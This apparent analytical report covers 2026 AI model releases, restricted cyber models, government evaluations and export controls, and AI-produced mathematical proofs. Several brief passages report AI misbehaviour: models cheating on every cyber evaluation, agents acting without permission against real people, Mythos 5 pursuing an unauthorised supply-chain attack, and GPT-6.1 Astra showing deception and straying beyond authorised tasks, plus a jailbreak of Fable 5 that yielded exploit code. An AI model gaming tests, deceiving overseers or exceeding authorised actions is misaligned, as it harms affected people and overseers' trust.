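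Both companies were also courting governments. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cybersecurity staff in Washington on 21 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). That week it also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Government applicants had to pass the same checks as commercial ones. Anthropic was in a more awkward position because the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards, though the National Security Agency was still testing Mythos.

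### Greater ability or fewer refusals

GPT-5.4-Cyber was mostly GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests for legitimate security work, though OpenAI also added some abilities, such as analysing a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview on 7 May for people who protect critical infrastructure. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI said it did not intend the new model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to do better on every security test.

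By then OpenAI offered three levels of access:

- Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code and checking fixes.
- A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused least, under stricter identity checks and monitoring.

Refusals make it harder to tell from a score whether a model has become more capable. Suppose a model could solve 80 of 100 security tasks but refuses 20 of those 80, so it scores 60. If its developer removed the refusals, the score would rise to 80 even though the model's capabilities had not changed.

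Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) compares an OpenAI model with Mythos. An updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, released on 22 June, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. OpenAI had evidently caught up on this test, but the scores do not show how much of its improvement came from greater skill.

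Mythos Preview was different because it was a new general-purpose model from Anthropic, and its skill at security was one result of much better coding and reasoning. OpenAI's closest equivalent was GPT-5.5, which the public could use from late April.

### The AI Security Institute's comparison

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, provided the best independent evidence about both models. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

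GPT-5.5 completed the simulation in 2 of 10 runs a few weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. Axios took this to mean that Mythos, which completed 3 of 10, was narrowly ahead, but ten runs each are too few to show that. With five completions in total, a difference of one was the smallest possible.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the AI Security Institute published in May, reported a wider gap. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. This is still weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at that simulation, because two equally good models that completed nine of 20 runs between them would differ by at least three runs about 37% of the time. But the newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in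 3 of 10 runs, and no model had completed it before.

Mythos Preview improved between its two versions without a new release, so a reader of the April results would have underestimated what the model could do by May.

The institute could compare the two companies' models on a test that neither company had designed. The public had some reason to doubt Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview, because a company can choose which tests it publishes, and Anthropic could gain customers from a reputation for having the most powerful model even while it restricted access. The institute confirmed that the model was a real advance and explained the limits of the evidence.

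The institute's simulated networks had no defenders responding to an attack, and models started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems under those conditions, but said it did not know whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the first version's failure at Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

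Government tests also have problems. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may not always reflect the skill a test is meant to measure. The institute also disclosed that AI agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations during a routine test. In October it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which targets software that other organisations rely on. Outsiders learned something important about the model, but the testing itself had put people at risk.

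The institute also depends on companies for access to unreleased models. OpenAI says it gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to both the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The export control order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards and passed some questions about cybersecurity and biology to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only approved organisations could use it. The week before, Anthropic had expanded access to Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

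The public thus got a model of this class 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Competition may have contributed, since GPT-5.5 had been public for more than six weeks. Anthropic's own account concerns safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. By contrast, Google had moved safety staff onto products during its code red.

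Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere from using either model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. At the end of June, the company explained that it had done this because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

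The government's letter did not give details of its concern. Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including GPT-5.5, and said they could do the same things. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

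The government's treatment of OpenAI gives some support to Anthropic's argument that the problem was minor, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI released the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber with no apparent objection from the government. Axios could not establish why the government didn't object, and noted reports that personal clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the order. However, OpenAI gave its most permissive model only to vetted users, while Fable 5 had been open to everyone.

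On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after losing it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocked the technique Amazon had reported. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

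Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It proposed judging a jailbreak by how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Without an agreed standard, a company cannot predict which jailbreak will lead a government to intervene, so it cannot be sure that a model will stay available after launch.

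### GPT-5.6 and the government's review

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, each of which the government had approved. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to release the model in stages, but had not expected limits this strict. OpenAI complied, but argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

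The administration approved a wider release after more tests and meetings. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July (Reuters, *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*, The Express Tribune, 2026). If OpenAI would otherwise have opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the government delayed it by 13 days. The delay may have been shorter, since OpenAI might have withheld the model from some customers anyway.

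OpenAI had started showing the government GPT-5.6 around late May, before Anthropic launched Fable 5, which suggests that the June preview was not simply an attempt to win customers while Fable 5 was unavailable. The delay before GPT-5.6's public launch also gave competitors an opportunity. Fable 5 returned eight days before that launch, and on 8 July Elon Musk said his company was making its leading model, Grok 4.5, available to the public.

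An executive order of 2 June lets developers submit their most capable models for up to 30 days of government review before releasing them to trusted partners. This could slow responses to a rival's launch. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3, and a company that used the full 30 days could not respond that quickly unless it had submitted its model before the rival's launch. Because the review is voluntary, a company under enough pressure might skip it.

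### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that poor results in its own tests had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

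Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. On 6 October Anthropic offered qualifying security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI still did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for a new Astra model.

In this case OpenAI accepted a commercial cost that it had tried to avoid with GPT-4o, when it set the launch date before the final tests were done. One decision does not show that OpenAI would always do so, and its loss was limited because it soon had another model to sell. Still, in November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

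Outsiders learned that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, but they could not examine the model to see how bad the problem was. They knew more about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. On the day of the Reuters report, the AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

### Who got access first

| Model | Approved organisations | General public |
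|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, and several weeks earlier for some | Not released |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Not released |
| GPT-5.5 | Late April, with fewer refusals for verified defenders | Late April |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Not released |
| Mythos 5 | 9 to 12 June; some US organisations again after 26 June | Not released |
| Fable 5 | Same as the public | 9 to 12 June, then from 1 July |
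| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, about 20 companies | 9 July |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not released | Not released |

Large companies and governments gained the most from these releases. They could try the models on their own systems, while others mostly had to rely on published tests. In June Anthropic promised the US government more early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

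Anthropic and OpenAI also gained influence over the security industry by deciding which firms could use the best tools. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI published its criteria and automated its identity checks to make such decisions less arbitrary, which also gave smaller organisations, such as local water utilities, a better chance of access.

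The public could benefit without using the models, because a company that fixes a flaw protects everyone who runs its software. How much this helps depends on how long defenders have before attackers get similar tools. GPT-5.5 came out a little over two weeks after the Mythos announcement, but its safeguards blocked many of the most dangerous requests. Open-weight models are a greater concern because their safeguards are easy to remove. The AI Security Institute estimated in the summer that the best of these trailed closed models by four to seven months on cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026, and defenders had until then to fix flaws.

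## Mathematical results from unreleased models, 2025 to 2026

Most people could only read about Mythos Preview, but AI companies could use mathematics to show what an unreleased model can do, because readers can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, both did this with a school competition in July 2025. In September 2026, a rumour about a competitor's proof led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars looking for one of its own.

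### The olympiad of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems that need full written proofs. On Saturday 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned a gold-medal score by solving five of the six. Google DeepMind announced the same result for its own model on Monday 21 July. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI published right after the closing ceremony and before the party, while DeepMind waited. The olympiad's schedule largely determined when both companies announced, so rivalry can have moved either announcement by only a few days.

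OpenAI posted the model's proofs online, in a format Willison called slightly strange. Anyone who knew enough mathematics could check them, but the public could not test the model on other problems. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes OpenAI's warning that it did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics for several months. He also quotes Noam Brown, who said the model thought for hours, while o1 thought for seconds. The public therefore learned well before any release that OpenAI had a model that could reason for hours without tools.

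An exam has a fixed list of questions, so everyone could see that both models had failed one of them. When the companies turned to unsolved problems, they could publish only their successes.

### Unit distances, cryptography and Astra

In May 2026, OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing, for example, has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than *n*, staying below *n*^(1+ε) for any small ε > 0 once *n* is large enough. OpenAI's model proved that some arrangements exceed this bound.

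Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called OpenAI's disproof the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have published if people had done it alone. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. Routine testing is enough to explain the date, without pressure from a competitor.

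Some of that summer's results came from models the public could use, so people who doubted a result could try the same model on a problem of their own. Fortune (2026) reported that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. OpenAI timed its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, to coincide with the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

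In late July, Anthropic published weaknesses in cryptography that its restricted model, Mythos Preview, had found. A few days later, around 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Each solved a problem on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. OpenAI also posted versions of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

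Willison (2026) described OpenAI's announcement as its turn to "flex". The two companies' announcements were close together but concerned different subjects. OpenAI must have started on the ten proofs and their Lean versions before it saw Anthropic's results, so Anthropic affected, at most, the day OpenAI chose for its announcement.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The evidence that a rival changed the schedule is much better for OpenAI's next result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid with velocity *u*, pressure *p*, viscosity (internal friction) *ν*, external force *f* and a constant density of 1, they are

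∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it from pressure, friction and anything outside the fluid, such as a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems.

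The institute listed four statements, and proving any one settles the question. Under statements A and B, a flow with no external force stays smooth forever. Under C and D, some smooth force makes a smooth flow break down. OpenAI's model proved C and D with a fluid that starts at rest. A smooth force stirs it into a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins faster and faster, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

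The hard part is keeping the force smooth. Rearranging the first equation gives

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*∇²*u*.

The terms on the right become enormous as the vortex speeds up, so they have to cancel almost exactly.

Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the general approach, which builds a flow from an infinite sequence of layers, each with a smooth force. But an infinite sum of smooth forces can be rough. For example, the waves sin(*x*), sin(2*x*)/2, sin(4*x*)/4 and so on are all smooth, and their sum never exceeds 2, but each has a slope of 1 at *x* = 0, so the slope of the sum there is infinite. By 2023 the pair had shown that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down under a rough force, but nobody had yet shown this for a smooth force.

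### How a rumour started the search

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, were working on that last step using several companies' models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster has described the work as a personal collaboration, with neither man's employer officially involved.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August when its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They decided to try the new model on all the open ones. Sam Altman later wrote that the rumours concerned Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).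 The rumours were wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem, a step towards Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI's search went as follows:

1. Staff gave each problem to separate groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove statements A and B, and others C and D.
2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and proved that a flow can break down with no external force at all.
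3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
4. After the groups had tried different approaches, staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups.
5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of roughly 10,000 found the proof. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

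Buckmaster and Alpöge published just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI followed about 12 hours later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they had planned to keep working on a more elegant write-up but felt they had to move faster once word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised, saying that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

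Buckmaster's explanation is some of the clearest evidence of a pull-forward in any of these episodes. He gave it on the day he published, even though doing so embarrassed him. He has said they would have preferred to spend weeks on the papers, so OpenAI probably pulled publication forward by a few weeks. The haste made the papers harder to read but the theorems no less certain, because Lean had already checked them.

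OpenAI has acknowledged that the rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge also prompted it to act, but it is harder to say when the company would otherwise have solved the problem. It regularly tests models on open problems during development, and four weeks later it published hundreds of results, apparently from the same model. This suggests it would have tried Navier–Stokes by early October anyway. However, it might not have succeeded, because each of the October results took far less computing, and OpenAI might never have put 10,000 agents on one problem if it hadn't thought a competitor had solved it.

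In 2022, a rumour about Claude had reportedly led OpenAI to ship ChatGPT in two weeks. This time OpenAI confirmed the rumour's role itself.

### The dispute over credit and data

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned in early September which approach he and Alpöge were using, and then concentrated on it. According to Scientific American, he says OpenAI already had a team on the problem but turned to "forcing", the use of an external force, only after hearing about the pair's work. He also asked whether the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex could have helped OpenAI's model, but has said he does not know whether OpenAI used their data.

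OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. OpenAI also argued that the proofs differed significantly. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's method was quite different from the pair's for the Euler problem but similar for the Navier–Stokes proof.

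The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both sides drew on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read papers online. OpenAI had also assigned groups to all four statements, so some of them would have tried an external force anyway. However, Buckmaster and Alpöge had finished their Euler proof six days before OpenAI began training the new model, so their drafts could have influenced it through its training data. Only OpenAI's records of that data could settle whether they did.

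The two sides also disagree about a conversation on 6 September, after OpenAI had checked its proof and contacted the pair. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority. According to Axios, Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to make the exchange public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and apologised for one remark. Altman backed Bubeck.

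OpenAI has recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an external force and does not intend to claim the $1 million. The dispute may still make researchers more careful about which tools they use for unpublished work. Axios asked what happens when the company that sells scientists their tools can also compete with them using far greater resources.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. One proves the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another gives a way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps. The first is dated 23 September and the second 2 October, so OpenAI held them for at least 13 and 4 days respectively.

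There is little sign that a competitor hurried this release. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and drew on the group's published recommendations. The link to those recommendations is dated 29 September, a week before the release. If the consultation affected the timing, it probably delayed the release.

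*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the results OpenAI had published. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for difficult mathematics. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was doing more than searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

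Even experts found most of the papers hard to read, according to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog, asked Anthropic's Claude for a clearer version of the unique games proof and got one. His co-author wondered why OpenAI had not done the same.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, in part because mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, imagined the mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, who had sent him pages of unexpected formulas. But Aaronson also wanted mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, and thought people would need to understand the ideas before they could use them.

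### Two refutations of the exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. Anthropic published its own refutation within hours.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* attempts. ETH states that every algorithm needs exponentially many steps, at least 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* > 0.

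Both companies' algorithms take about 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, ignoring a constant factor in the exponent. Dividing that exponent by *n* leaves log log *n* / √log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, eventually falling below any *c*. It shrinks very slowly, and with base-2 logarithms and no constant factor, it is about 0.66 when *n* is 2^100 and 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000.

The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than a computer could store. The refutation matters to theorists because, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed ETH or something stronger.

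Both models found their algorithms on 16 October, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). OpenAI's first write-up was unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. That takes the date to 26 October, so OpenAI seems to have published as soon as it had a readable paper.

Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) after OpenAI's paper, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Pearl's *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (2026) had covered OpenAI's announcement by 8:13 p.m. Eastern time on 26 October. The paper-sharing site Hexagon listed Anthropic's paper about five hours later, at 10:12 p.m. Pacific time. Anthropic may have posted it elsewhere slightly earlier, but the paper mentions OpenAI's result, so Anthropic knew about it before finishing the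 text.

OpenAI's announcement probably prompted Anthropic to publish that evening, since each day Anthropic waited would have made its claim to an independent discovery less convincing. Neither company appears to have confirmed this, and Anthropic had given no target date. It had already spent up to ten days improving the presentation and producing a Lean proof, so the paper must have been close to ready. The announcement most likely moved publication forward by a few days, and may not have moved it at all.

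The companies handled outside review differently. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study them. For the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), OpenAI recruited the complexity theorist Ryan Williams. He brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Novaknown reports that they took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers and relied on other copies of its models to compare the Lean proof with the printed one.

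Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem in the file, but a reader still has to check that this theorem matches the one in the paper. Outsiders could check this because both companies published their files. Szeider read OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a slightly slower running time that still refutes ETH. Two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler proofs within two days.

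AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) now calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

### Failures, costs, safety and access

In Levy's model of vaporware, customers cannot tell an honest announcement from a false one. A proof makes an announcement more believable, because a company cannot publish a correct solution to a famous problem unless a person or an AI has solved it. Readers still have to trust the company about how much its staff helped. In the Navier–Stokes search, OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed on the best ideas, which readers could not have learned from the proof.

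Readers also cannot tell from a proof how often the model failed. When OpenAI published the ten Astra results, Willison pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had tried. In October, OpenAI disclosed that the model had solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. If Astra had succeeded at the same rate in August, OpenAI would have needed to try about 108 problems to get ten results. The true number could be much lower, since OpenAI may have picked easier problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%.

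The costs varied widely. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems in September would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. The table uses that price for Navier–Stokes and for Anthropic's ETH result, although neither company has said what its internal model costs to run.

| Work | Disclosed or estimated use | Approximate cost |
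|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, cryptography | Not given in tokens | $100,000 |
| Astra, ten results | Not given in tokens | Under $2,000 each |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | 130 billion tokens | $6.5 million |
| OpenAI, October results | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro each, on average | $100 to $1,000 each |
| Anthropic, core ETH algorithm | 14 million tokens | $700 |

Bubeck's own estimate for Navier–Stokes, several million dollars, is consistent with this. The smaller figures cover only the problems the model solved. If each of the 4,000 problems in October cost as much as a solved one, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million in total. The cost of failed attempts matters to anyone judging what the model could do for them, because a mathematician with one problem has to pay whether or not the model solves it.

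Proofs give outsiders almost no information about safety. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in alignment tests, and a reader could not have found such a problem in its mathematics. In the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had kept the safeguards it uses for all frontier evaluations, including monitoring and isolation. It did not describe how the 10,000 agents had behaved, although they had sent one another 2.7 million messages while working. For the October release, it published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

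People had to wait to use the models. Buckmaster was using Astra to check his arguments by early September, about five weeks after OpenAI published the ten results. The model that solved Navier–Stokes was still in training when OpenAI announced the proof. Four weeks later, the company said only that it was "working to responsibly release" the model, and in the meantime OpenAI chose which problems to give it.
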